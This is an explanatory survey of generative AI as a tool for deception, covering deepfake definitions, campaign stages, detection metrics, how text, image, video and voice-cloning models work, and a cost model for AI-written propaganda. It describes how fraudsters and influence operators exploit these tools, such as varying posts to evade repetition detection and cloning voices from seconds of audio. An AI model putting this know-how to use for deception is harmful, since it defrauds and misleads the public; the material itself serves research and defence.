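# Generative AI as a Tool for Producing Deceptive Text, Images, Video and Audio

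## What deceptive synthetic content is and how it is studied

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images, video or sound and then produces new material of the same kind. People use it to draft letters, illustrate articles and dub films. They also use it to deceive, such as by phoning a parent in a copy of their child's voice or giving hundreds of fake social media accounts faces and opinions. Forgers could already do most of this, but generative models have made it faster and removed much of the need for skill. Researchers find it harder to establish whether this has led to much more deception, and whether people or software can still tell fakes from the real thing. They study these questions with several kinds of evidence, each of which is prone to a typical kind of error.

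### Terms

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) defines generative AI as technology designed to create content such as text, images, audio and video. The best-known type is the large language model (LLM), which writes text by predicting one word fragment after another. Synthetic content is anything that a generative model has made or altered, whether or not it deceives. Official definitions can be wider. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* quotes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms". Those algorithms need not be AI, so the definition would cover a good deal of ordinary photo editing.

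A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio recording that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted sexual videos with other people's faces swapped in without their consent. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) examined how scholars have defined the word since. They had a language model extract definitions from 826 peer-reviewed papers, then reviewed by hand the 120 cases where the model's reasoning and answer disagreed. Of the 659 papers with a definition, 95.3% described replacing one person's identity with another's. An intent to deceive was assumed in 94.7%, while only 16.7% discussed honest uses (a paper could do both). The percentages are approximate because the model inferred some of the definitions, but the method is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

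European Union law defines deepfakes much more broadly. Under the AI Act, a deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered by AI, that resembles an existing person, animal, thing, place or event and that somebody could mistake for genuine or true. The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines on that clause, takes "existing" to include whatever could plausibly exist, so a realistic portrait of someone who never lived qualifies, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. An advertiser's AI image that makes the product look better than it is also qualifies. The definition does not require intent to deceive. Counting deepfakes in this sense gives a very different number from counting face swaps, and published totals do not always make clear which was counted.

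A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. It becomes a deepfake when someone uses it to attribute to that person words they never spoke. If an actor lets a publisher clone her voice for an audiobook and a notice tells listeners that the voice is cloned, the use is not deceptive.

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, and misinformation is such content spread without that intent. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Language models blur the line between disinformation and misinformation because they sometimes state falsehoods that nobody intended. In *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience*, a survey by Google staff, Chung, Chaddha and colleagues (2026) distinguish these accidents from deliberate campaigns but treat both as the same threat because both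 leave people with worse information. That is reasonable for a company filtering a platform, but it works less well for anyone studying deception, because intent is what separates a lie from an error. Intent is not visible in a file, so investigators have to infer it from who ran the accounts, who paid and what else they posted.

### Synthetic content that is honest, and deception without AI

An AI picture of a minister dressed as a clown is synthetic content, but it deceives nobody if the cartoonist who publishes it labels it as satire. People can also deceive without AI, for example by posting a genuine photograph of a ten-year-old flood and claiming that it shows last night's storm. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) calls this second practice "contextual distortion" and lists it among the kinds of deepfake when synthetic overlays, selective edits or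 a deceptive narration do the reframing. That stretches the word a long way, but it highlights a practical problem. Software can correctly report that the flood photograph is free of AI, but that result doesn't help the user judge whether to believe the caption.

Plenty of real material falls between these two examples. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes AI pictures of Kenyan protesters carrying Russian flags, which apparently nobody meant to pass off as photographs. The pictures illustrated an accusation, and a viewer could recognize them as fake and still believe the accusation. Conversely, when an operator gives an invented account a generated face, readers are deceived about who is posting, even though every post may be accurate.

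### The stages of a deception

Most deceptions have five stages: someone chooses a target, makes the content and distributes it, the target believes it, and someone benefits. In a voice fraud against a company, for example, a fraudster chooses a clerk who can authorise payments, clones the chief executive's voice and phones the clerk, who believes the caller and transfers the money. In propaganda, the benefit is usually a changed vote or a discouraged opponent, which is much harder to observe than a bank transfer.

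Published models divide the sequence in other ways. The framework in *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, begins with reconnaissance of the audience. Operators then build personas and accounts, produce content, amplify it and argue with users directly, and the operation ends when people change their minds or act. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, adapt the "kill chain" of cybersecurity, in which a defender can stop an attack by breaking one link. Their last stage is evading attribution, whereas a fraudster's would be getting the money. They note that real campaigns do not follow the stages in order, because stages overlap and repeat, and that a person can be deceived by content that nobody aimed at them.

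Generative AI has made content easier and cheaper to produce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that many of the tools are free or cheap, need no technical expertise and allow anonymous use. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), a study of people who work on abuse of online platforms, one practitioner said that a single prompt can now be used to request disinformation in ten languages at once.

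How much cheap generation helps a deceiver depends on what the other stages cost. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. If an operation spends a fifth of its budget on writing and the rest on accounts, advertising and staff, free writing saves it only that fifth. In telephone fraud, by contrast, the call costs almost nothing, and the hard part used to be sounding like the right person. One would therefore expect cheap fakes to matter more for impersonation than for mass propaganda.

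AI has since begun to reach the other stages. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a phishing email (a message that lures its reader into a harmful click) that a model wrote from an AI-made profile of the recipient, so AI helped choose the approach as well as the wording. AI also changes distribution. Operators of fake account networks used to paste the same text repeatedly, and platforms caught them by the repetition. Chung and colleagues point out that a model can give each account its own version of the story. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had already predicted changes in who runs such operations, how they behave and what they publish.

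### From face swaps to video with sound

The 2017 face swaps required many pictures of the victim and some patience with software. In 2019 the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist began showing a new photorealistic face each time a visitor refreshed the page, and operators of fake accounts soon started using these faces. They could not choose what the face looked like, and the portraits had recurring faults, such as mismatched earrings and lopsided glasses, which journalists taught readers to look for. Convincing machine-generated text appeared at about the same time. OpenAI's GPT-2 could write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and its successor GPT-3 could write a passable news article in 2020.

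Text-to-image tools reached the public in 2022 with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Users could now describe the person they wanted and specify details such as glasses or a monument in the background. DFRLab found that this made much of the earlier advice on spotting fake faces useless, and its own newer list of clues (misshapen hands, misspelt text, lighting that is too good) has also been going out of date. Bengio and colleagues ran one prompt, for a person explaining cell division in a university meeting room, on four leading image tools released between March 2022 and November 2025. The results become much more realistic from the first tool to the last.

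Voice cloning from a few seconds of speech existed by 2020, but it became a cheap consumer service in 2023. In 2025, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 generated video with matching speech and sound from a written description. Gazis and colleagues argue that generated video shifts the danger from tampering with evidence to inventing whole events.

By late 2026, a person with no training can produce synthetic text, images, video and audio, often for free. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the EU's AI Act has required professional users to disclose their deepfakes since 2 August 2026, with a lighter form of disclosure for evident satire and fiction. Fraudsters will ignore this requirement. Research lags behind the tools, and the text experiment that Loth and colleagues published in August 2026 used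 GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and other models of that generation. Such findings probably overstate people's ability to recognise what current models write.

### Kinds of evidence

Cost models estimate how much a deceiver saves by using generative AI. They are only as good as their inputs, which are often guesses, and different plausible guesses can give very different results. In an invented example, a propagandist needs 15 minutes to write a post by hand. If checking a machine draft takes one minute and half the drafts are usable, each usable post takes two minutes. If checking takes five minutes and only one draft in three is usable, each usable post takes 15 minutes, so the machine saves no time.

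Platforms, AI companies and independent investigators publish reports on operations they have observed. These reports show what actual propagandists do with the tools, which models and experiments cannot. But investigators tend to catch careless operators. DFRLab linked several accounts to one network by their nearly identical portraits, which probably came from an image tool that returns four variations at a time. An operator who used only one portrait from each batch would not have left this clue. AI companies see only what passes through their own services, so they cannot see how people use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine.

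Reports of single cases, mostly frauds and sexual images, are also selective, because journalists and incident databases record what victims disclose and editors find interesting. Bengio and colleagues observe that embarrassment keeps many people and companies silent. A bank, for example, has little reason to disclose that a cloned voice deceived its staff. Monthly reports of AI-generated content in the OECD's incident database have risen since 2021, but the rise could reflect more incidents, more attention from reporters, or both.

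Some researchers try to do better by measuring how much of a defined body of material is synthetic. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. This is a useful corrective to alarm, but the 1% includes only items that one person noticed were misleading and another recognised as AI-made, so it misses the best fakes. The true share could be a good deal higher, though the count gives no evidence that it is.

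Experiments show people known fakes and known originals, so researchers don't miss fakes that nobody has detected, but the setting is artificial. Loth and colleagues had 504 people judge news fragments in an online tool, using one slider for human or machine and another for real or fake, and collected 2,438 judgments. The participants knew that some items were fake, and judging them was their only task. Unlike readers on a real platform, they couldn't see which friend had shared an item, read the replies or check other outlets. Some of this context would help readers and some would mislead them, so it is unclear whether the experiment overstates or understates how well people spot fakes.

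Tests of detectors, the software that estimates whether an item is synthetic, become less reliable as their collections of fakes go out of date. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that detectors did about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the standard test sets. New generators leave different traces, and platforms alter these further when they compress and re-encode uploads.

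### Accuracy, false positive rate and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of all items that a person or a detector judges correctly. If someone sees 50 real photographs and 50 fakes, and is right about 40 of the real ones and 30 of the fakes, her accuracy is 70%. Guessing would give about 50%. An accuracy figure means little without the mix of real and fake items behind it. In a feed of 1,000 pictures with ten fakes, software that labels every picture real is 99% accurate but detects none of the fakes. Even careful papers can leave the mix unclear. Loth and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 58.4% for recognising AI text, but 47.8% for quick answers and 56.4% for slower ones. An average of two numbers cannot exceed both, so the figures presumably cover different sets of items.

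The false positive rate is the share of real items that a person or detector wrongly calls synthetic. A detector that flags 10 out of 200 genuine photographs has a rate of 5%. When real items greatly outnumber fakes, as they do almost everywhere, even a 5% rate can mean that most flagged items are real. For example, suppose 10,000 of a million uploaded pictures are synthetic. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes at a 5% false positive rate would correctly flag 9,000 pictures and wrongly flag 49,500, so about 85% of the pictures it flags would be real.

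Most detectors return a score instead of a verdict, and whoever runs them picks the threshold above which an item counts as fake. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real item, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real photographs score 0.5 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a fake and a real photograph, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector catches two of the three fakes and flags no real photographs. At 0.45, it catches the same two fakes but also flags one real photograph, a false positive rate of 50%. The AUROC is 83% in both cases, so researchers who publish only that number leave out how many real items a user would wrongly flag.

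## How AI models generate text, images, video and speech

A generative model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of parameters, which start as random values. During training, a program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a vast number of examples. The network learns patterns such as grammar and the way light falls on a face from these examples, without anyone writing rules for them. Methods for different media differ mainly in the task the network is trained to do. That task also strongly affects what a deceiver no longer needs to supply and what mistakes remain in the output.

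### Text: one token after another

A language model is trained to continue a text. Developers split a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually does. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example "The quick brown fox", after which the model should favour "jumps". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model that had learned nothing would give every token, including "jumps", a probability of about 0.003%.

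The training text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it and developers can use almost any writing they can collect. *Large Language Models* (2025), an article on uses of the technology in physics, puts the usual amount of text at a hundred billion to a hundred trillion tokens.

To write, the model repeats the same step. It computes the probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again for the longer text. The central formula describes the probability of a whole text:

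$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the formula multiplies the probabilities of each token given all the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "minister" 0.1 after "The", and "resigned" 0.05 after "The minister". The probability of the three-word sequence is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. Most major models still train on this objective, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a study of the networks' inner workings.

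A model can write in many voices because each probability in the formula depends on all the earlier text, including the user's request. If the text so far is an angry Polish forum post, the likely next words are those that angry Poles write on forums. A description of a retired nurse from Ohio makes the vocabulary and complaints of such a person more likely. Developers don't have to build a separate model for each language or persona, although quality is lower in languages with little training text.

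A language model can word the same message in many ways because of how it picks each token. The simplest rule, described in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is to always take the most likely token, which gives the same text every time for a given prompt. Most chatbots instead pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If a social media post has 100 places where two tokens would work equally well, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions of it, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Most of them make the same point, so every account in a fake network can post a different one.

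A model trained only to continue text is awkward to use. A request for a letter of complaint might produce a list of further writing exercises, because that is what often follows such a sentence on a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described OpenAI's remedy, which had three steps:

1. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a range of requests. OpenAI then trained its model GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests with answers of this kind, using the same next-token task as before.
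2. The contractors ranked alternative answers that models had written to about 33,000 requests. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. GPT-3 produced answers to another 31,000 requests, and training shifted its parameters towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the retrained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion, so a small amount of human feedback had made more difference than a hundredfold increase in size. The requests were mostly in English, yet the retrained model sometimes followed instructions in other languages too. Retraining also made the model easier for propagandists to use, because they could ask for the text they wanted instead of devising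 an opening that only that text could plausibly follow. Developers use the same kind of training to make models refuse some requests.

Language models made it faster to write text and, above all, easier to produce it in a foreign language. But an operator who cannot read that language cannot check what the model wrote.

Language models typically err by stating falsehoods fluently, because training rewards probable wording whether or not it is true. *PretrainRL* (2026) attributes much of the problem to facts that appear rarely in the training text, which models are prone to get wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that instruction training cut the rate of invented details from 41% to 21% in tasks where the answer should have used only supplied material. Those rates are for models from 2022, but the cause of the errors remains. Deceivers may not care much about accuracy, though a supposed local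 resident who gets the name of the high street wrong will arouse suspicion. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, but by late 2026 models can keep up an invented person's biography and manner through a long exchange, and their remaining faults are mostly in content rather than grammar.

### Images: a generator and a discriminator

In 2019, fake accounts began to use faces generated with a method that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues had proposed in 2014 in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The method trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated pictures, and estimates the probability that each is real.

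Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's parameters, so that it better separates real pictures from generated ones, and adjusting the generator's parameters, so that its pictures get higher scores from the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, because competition forces both to improve. The generator never receives a real photograph. Its only information about the real world comes from the discriminator's scores and from how those scores would change if the generated picture were slightly different.

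The objective puts both aims into one expression:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

For a real photograph $x$, $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is real. $G(z)$ is the picture that the generator makes from random numbers $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many examples. The expression is high when real photographs score near 1 and generated pictures near 0, so the discriminator is trained to maximise it and the generator to minimise it. If real pictures score 0.9 and fakes 0.1, the value is about −0.21. If the discriminator is guessing and gives every picture 0.5, the value is about −1.39.

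Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this second value is the lowest the generator can achieve, and that it can do so only by reproducing the distribution of real pictures exactly. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't apply to real networks. This is one reason real generators leave traces.

The generator and discriminator in a generative adversarial network are hard to keep in balance during training. If the generator trains for too long while the discriminator is not updated, it may produce little beyond a handful of pictures that score well. Chen (2026) explains in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, a mathematical primer, that a language model can compute the exact probability of any text, whereas an adversarial network learns only by comparison and cannot compute the probability of a picture.

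### Images: diffusion

The image tools that reached the public in 2022 mostly use another method, diffusion. Its training task is to clean up a damaged picture. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this could match the quality of adversarial networks. The damage follows a simple formula:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,e$$

The original picture is $x_0$, and $e$ is random noise, like the snow on an untuned television. The number $a_t$ sets the mixture of the two, and it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases. When $a_t$ is 0.64, each pixel keeps 0.8 of its original value and receives 0.6 of the noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their settings, each pixel keeps about 0.28 of its original value halfway through and about 0.006 at the end, when almost nothing of the picture is left.

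The network then has to work out which noise went in. *Diffusion Models for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an introduction for applied mathematicians, describes it as a black box that takes a noisy picture and the step number, and returns an estimate of the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the real noise and the estimate $e_\theta$:

$$\|e-e_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

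This is a much easier arrangement to train than a contest between two networks, because there is always a known right answer.

To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the software removes a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise, and the procedure repeats until a clean picture is left. Small steps let the picture take shape gradually. Such noisy input is compatible with countless pictures, so rearranging the first formula to estimate $x_0$ in one step would produce a blurred average of them. Ho and colleagues observed that the broad layout appears first and the details last.

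So far the user has no influence on what appears. Text prompts enter through the training data, which pairs pictures with captions. The network receives the caption along with the noisy picture, except that now and then developers leave the caption blank. The same network can therefore estimate the noise with the prompt and without it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, combined the two estimates, which in a common version of the formula gives

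$$\tilde e=e_{\text{blank}}+s\,(e_{\text{prompt}}-e_{\text{blank}})$$

where $s$ is the strength of the guidance. Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At a strength of 3, the software uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.1, or 0.5, and so exaggerates whatever difference the prompt made. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes this as moving towards the prompted result and away from the unprompted one.

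*GLIDE* (2021) applied the technique to free text, so people could describe a scene in ordinary words. It also notes the known tradeoff that stronger guidance gives better pictures but less variety. This may partly explain why many AI images have the same polished look.

Diffusion models let a forger create an image from a written prompt, with little need for source photographs or editing skill. Previously, faking a picture of a politician in handcuffs required suitable photographs of both the politician and an arrest, plus the ability to match their light and perspective. Generative adversarial networks had already removed the need for source photographs, but only for one kind of subject at a time.

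The most detailed recent record of the flaws that remain in AI-generated images is a study of faces, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) inspected 100 portraits from each of five generators: three adversarial networks (StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD), Stable Diffusion 3.5 (an open-weight diffusion model from 2024) and the image tool that OpenAI offered with GPT-5 in 2025. The table gives the share of each generator's portraits with each flaw.

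| Flaw | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | GRAM-HD (2023) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Hair fused with skin | 20–50% | over 50% | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Hair too smooth | none | none | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% |
| Skin too smooth | none | none | none | over 50% | 1–20% |
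| Odd pattern in skin | 1–20% | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | none |

Improvement has not been steady. Newer methods eliminated anatomical mistakes such as extra teeth but introduced excessive smoothness, and the 2024 model produced odd skin more often than StyleGAN2 did four years earlier. Some of the differences could come from the annotators, because a different person labelled each generator's pictures, although one researcher reviewed all the labels. The GPT-5 portraits clearly have the fewest flaws on this list, and they are already a year old. A single face looking into the camera is also a fairly easy subject. Crowds, hands holding objects and background lettering give a generator many more chances to make mistakes.

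### Video: face swaps and moving lips

At first, people swapped faces by hand in photo-editing software. In 2017, a Reddit user published a network that automated the job. The network, described in the survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), has an encoder that reduces a picture of a face to a fairly short list of numbers and two decoders that each rebuild a picture from such a list.

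Call the two people Anna and Ben. During training, Anna's pictures pass through the encoder and then through Anna's decoder, and Ben's pass through the same encoder and then through Ben's decoder. Training reduces the difference between each rebuilt picture and its original. Since one encoder has to serve both people, its numbers come to describe what varies in either face, such as expression and the angle of the head. *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) explains that each decoder then supplies the fixed features of its own person. To make the swap, the software runs a frame of Ben through the encoder and rebuilds it with Anna's decoder:

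$$x_{\text{swap}}=D_{\text{Anna}}(E(x_{\text{Ben}}))$$

The result is Anna's face with Ben's expression. *MesoNet* (2018) describes how the software does this for every frame, keeps the original lighting and merges the new face back into the video. Ben's body and everything else in the shot remain real.

The method needed many pictures, and *OGAN* (2020) reports that training a single model took several days on high-end graphics processors. According to *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey, the network had to be retrained for every new pair of faces. Many later systems train once on a large number of faces and take the new identity from one or a few pictures, so a deceiver no longer needs a large collection of the victim's footage. Eyes were a persistent weakness. The usual measures of error capture them poorly, and the survey describes a system whose developers added a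 separate term for the direction of gaze. Swaps can also fail at the edge of the face or when a hand passes in front of it.

A related technique, face reenactment, keeps the victim's identity but changes the face's movements. Lip synchronisation is a narrower version that changes the mouth to match a soundtrack. A common design hides the lower half of the face in each frame and trains a network to fill it in to fit the speech. Another network scores how well the lips and sound match, much as a discriminator scores pictures. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of face swapping and reenactment, describes generators that take sound, video and text together as input.

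Lip synchronisation has an advantage over inventing a scene for deception, because the forger starts with a real recording of a speech and alters only a small part of each frame. Everything else, such as the flags, the speaker's suit and the audience, is authentic, and a viewer who remembers the event will recognise it. The forger still needs a convincing voice, so these fakes improved as voice cloning improved.

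### Video: whole scenes

Whole-scene generators don't need an existing recording. Most of them extend diffusion from a single picture to a block of frames. The noising formula stays the same, except that $x_0$ stands for a whole clip, and the network removes noise from all the frames together. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) mentions video among the fields where diffusion has achieved the best results. A user can also supply one picture, such as a holiday photograph, as the first frame, and the model generates a continuation that fits it, which can show the person in the photograph doing something that never happened.

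The hard part of generating video was keeping the frames consistent over time. If a model generated each frame separately, the video would flicker even if every frame were excellent, because details such as the pattern on a shirt would change slightly from one frame to the next. Consistency is harder to maintain in longer videos, since doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs of frames that have to be consistent with each other. A 30-second clip at 24 frames a second has 720 frames, which in full high definition is about 1.5 billion pixels.

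Some details in a generated video have to stay consistent across long gaps. A man who walks behind a pillar has to come out the other side in the same coat, even if he is hidden for several seconds. Developers can make a longer clip by generating a short piece and continuing from its last frames, but small errors then carry over from piece to piece, and a face may slowly turn into someone else's. Movement is also difficult, because a video of a glass falling off a table has to show it falling at the right speed and breaking the way glass does, whereas a still image only has to look plausible at one moment.

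In December 2025 the American developer Runway, which describes its 2023 model as the first publicly available video generator, presented consistency over time and control of motion as the main advances of its Gen-4.5 model (Runway, 2025). In November 2026 *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported that standard clips now ran 15–30 seconds, that buyers could routinely expect sound, and that one of the three best models had open weights.

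That ranking is based on blind votes in which people see two clips and choose the better one. This is a sensible test of quality, but it favors attractive clips that follow the prompt, and the clip voters like best might not be the one they would most easily mistake for a phone recording. Someone trying to deceive people may even prefer a worse picture, because blur and compression hide mistakes.

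Users have also gained more control over the output. *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a model released in late November that makes clips of up to 30 seconds with sound, either in one take or with cuts between shots. It accepts up to 20 pictures, videos and sound recordings as references per clip, and users can then change one part of the result while largely preserving the rest. Television news consists mostly of short shots, so a forger can imitate it by cutting between brief clips in which nothing has to stay consistent for long.

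Continuous generated video is still limited in length. Google's Genie 4, which generates scenes that a user can move through and alter in real time, doubled its maximum from one minute to about two, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). A forger would still have to assemble an hour of fake security-camera footage from many separate pieces. The other remaining fault is unnatural or stuttering movement, which gen-ai.news' *Vidu Q3 AI Video Model with Native Audio* (2026) still called a persistent problem across the field in September.

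Whole-scene models made it cheap to obtain source footage and to stage scenes that used to require filming, actors and locations. They also save time because the user doesn't have to train a model, whereas the 2020 face swap took days of training for each pair of people.

### Speech: a voice from a short sample

Modern voice cloning adapts next-token prediction, the method used to generate text. Sound is a continuous wave with no words or letters to predict, so developers use a neural codec, a network that compresses a recording into a sequence of codes from a fixed list and can turn such codes back into sound. A model can then predict the next code just as a language model predicts the next word. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced this approach with a Microsoft system called VALL-E.

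The clone begins with a short recording of the target and a transcript of it. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes the next steps for its successor. The system joins the transcript to the new sentence that the voice is to speak, and turns the recording into codes. The model then has a text of which only the first part has matching sound, and it continues the sound. The likeliest continuation of a recording in one person's voice is more speech in that same voice, so no step has to describe the voice or define what makes it recognisable. In simplified form,

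$$p(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid w,s)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(c_t\mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1},w,s)$$

where the $c_t$ are the new sound codes, $w$ is the written text and $s$ is the sample. It is the formula for text again, with two added conditions. VALL-E 2 predicts a first sequence of codes in this way, and a second model fills in the remaining detail before the codec turns everything into sound.

The amount of audio needed from the target has fallen a long way:

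- In 2017 Google's Tacotron 2 learned one voice from about 24 hours of studio recordings by a professional speaker.
- Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, demonstrated imitations from one minute of audio in the same year, though they sounded metallic.
- By 2018 Google researchers could work from a few seconds, with a looser likeness.
- In 2023 VALL-E needed three seconds, as *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) recounts.

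The quality differs between entries, so the list makes the decline in how much audio is needed from the target look smoother than it was. Voice cloning also still depends on recordings of other people. VALL-E needs only three seconds of the target's speech because it learned how voices in general behave from about 60,000 hours of English speech by thousands of people. For practical purposes the decline is over, since most people's voicemail greetings last longer than three seconds, and progress since 2023 has been mainly in how natural the result sounds and how closely it resembles the target's voice.

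Voice cloning has reduced the need for source audio and for skill at mimicry. A human impressionist can learn a few famous voices with long practice, but nobody trains to imitate an ordinary accountant. Cloning the accountant's voice takes no more work than cloning a president's, which is why the technique suits fraud against private individuals so well.

VALL-E also reproduces the emotion and the acoustic surroundings of the sample. A voice cloned from a sample recorded on a noisy street sounds as if the speaker is standing there, which suits a fake call from the scene of an accident but not one from an office. However good the model, three seconds of calm speech contain no information about how someone laughs, shouts or pronounces the name of the family dog. The model fills these gaps with what is typical of similar voices. The errors that remain in 2026 are therefore probably more in the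 speaker's habits than in the sound of the voice, and a close relative should be better able to notice them than a bank clerk.

Researchers measured the quality of these systems mostly on clean recordings of people reading aloud. VALL-E beat the best earlier system on two collections of such recordings, and the title of the VALL-E 2 paper claims "human parity". Reading aloud is easier to imitate than an argument with interruptions. But a telephone line removes much of the fine detail that might distinguish a clone from the real person, so even a slightly imperfect clone may be good enough for a phone call.

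People used to assemble these pieces themselves, but by late 2026 that work was becoming automated. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (深眸财经, 2026), a column on the Chinese site DoNews, recounts an experiment by the video maker Nate Herk with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Herk gave the model one open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about its own release. It did the research, wrote the script, used other tools to create an artificial presenter and a narration in a cloned voice, and edited the result with music and sound effects. This was a single demonstration, and people are less likely to publish failed attempts.

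## What fakes cost to make: cost models and tests of refusal

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much a propagandist would save by having a language model write social media posts. The estimate covers producing the text but not accounts, advertising or management. Musser had almost no data on propagandists who used AI, so the inputs came from press reports about Russian propaganda offices and from studies of programmers. Those inputs are now more outdated than the formula, which is easy to update with current prices.

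### Writing by hand and checking drafts

A worker who earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour costs *w*/*L* per post. Musser took wages from 2014 and 2015 job advertisements by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory", and from a job offer that a reporter for the news site *Fontanka* received in 2022 from a similar outfit, Cyber Front Z. These wages range from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, depending on the exchange rate and the length of the working month. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20–25 an hour, while the older agency expected five or six tweets an hour. Musser drew wages and output at random from these ranges, which gave an average cost of 44 cents a post.

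That average describes neither organisation well. Cyber Front Z paid less and demanded more, so its comments cost about 6 to 14 cents each, while the Internet Research Agency's tweets cost from 46 cents to $1.91. An operation with costs as low as Cyber Front Z's has much less to gain from AI than the average suggests.

In the AI version, a model drafts posts and a person approves, lightly edits or discards them:

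$$\text{cost per usable post}=\frac{\dfrac{w}{aL}+IC}{p}$$

Here *a* is the number of drafts a worker can request and review in the time it takes to write one post, *IC* is the computing cost of a draft, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. The formula divides by *p* because the operation also pays for the drafts it throws away.

Suppose a post costs 44 cents to write by hand, a worker can review five AI drafts in the time it takes to write one post, computing costs one cent per draft, and half the drafts are usable. Reviewing a draft then costs 8.8 cents, so each draft costs 9.8 cents in total. A usable post takes two drafts on average and costs about 20 cents, 55% less than one written by hand. The two methods cost the same when about 22% of drafts are usable (9.8/44 ≈ 0.22).

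Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of inputs. On average, AI became cheaper than writing posts by hand once 25% of drafts were usable, though the break-even point ranged from 12% to 51% in the middle 95% of runs. With a highly reliable model, the saving reached about 70%. If three quarters of drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a range from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

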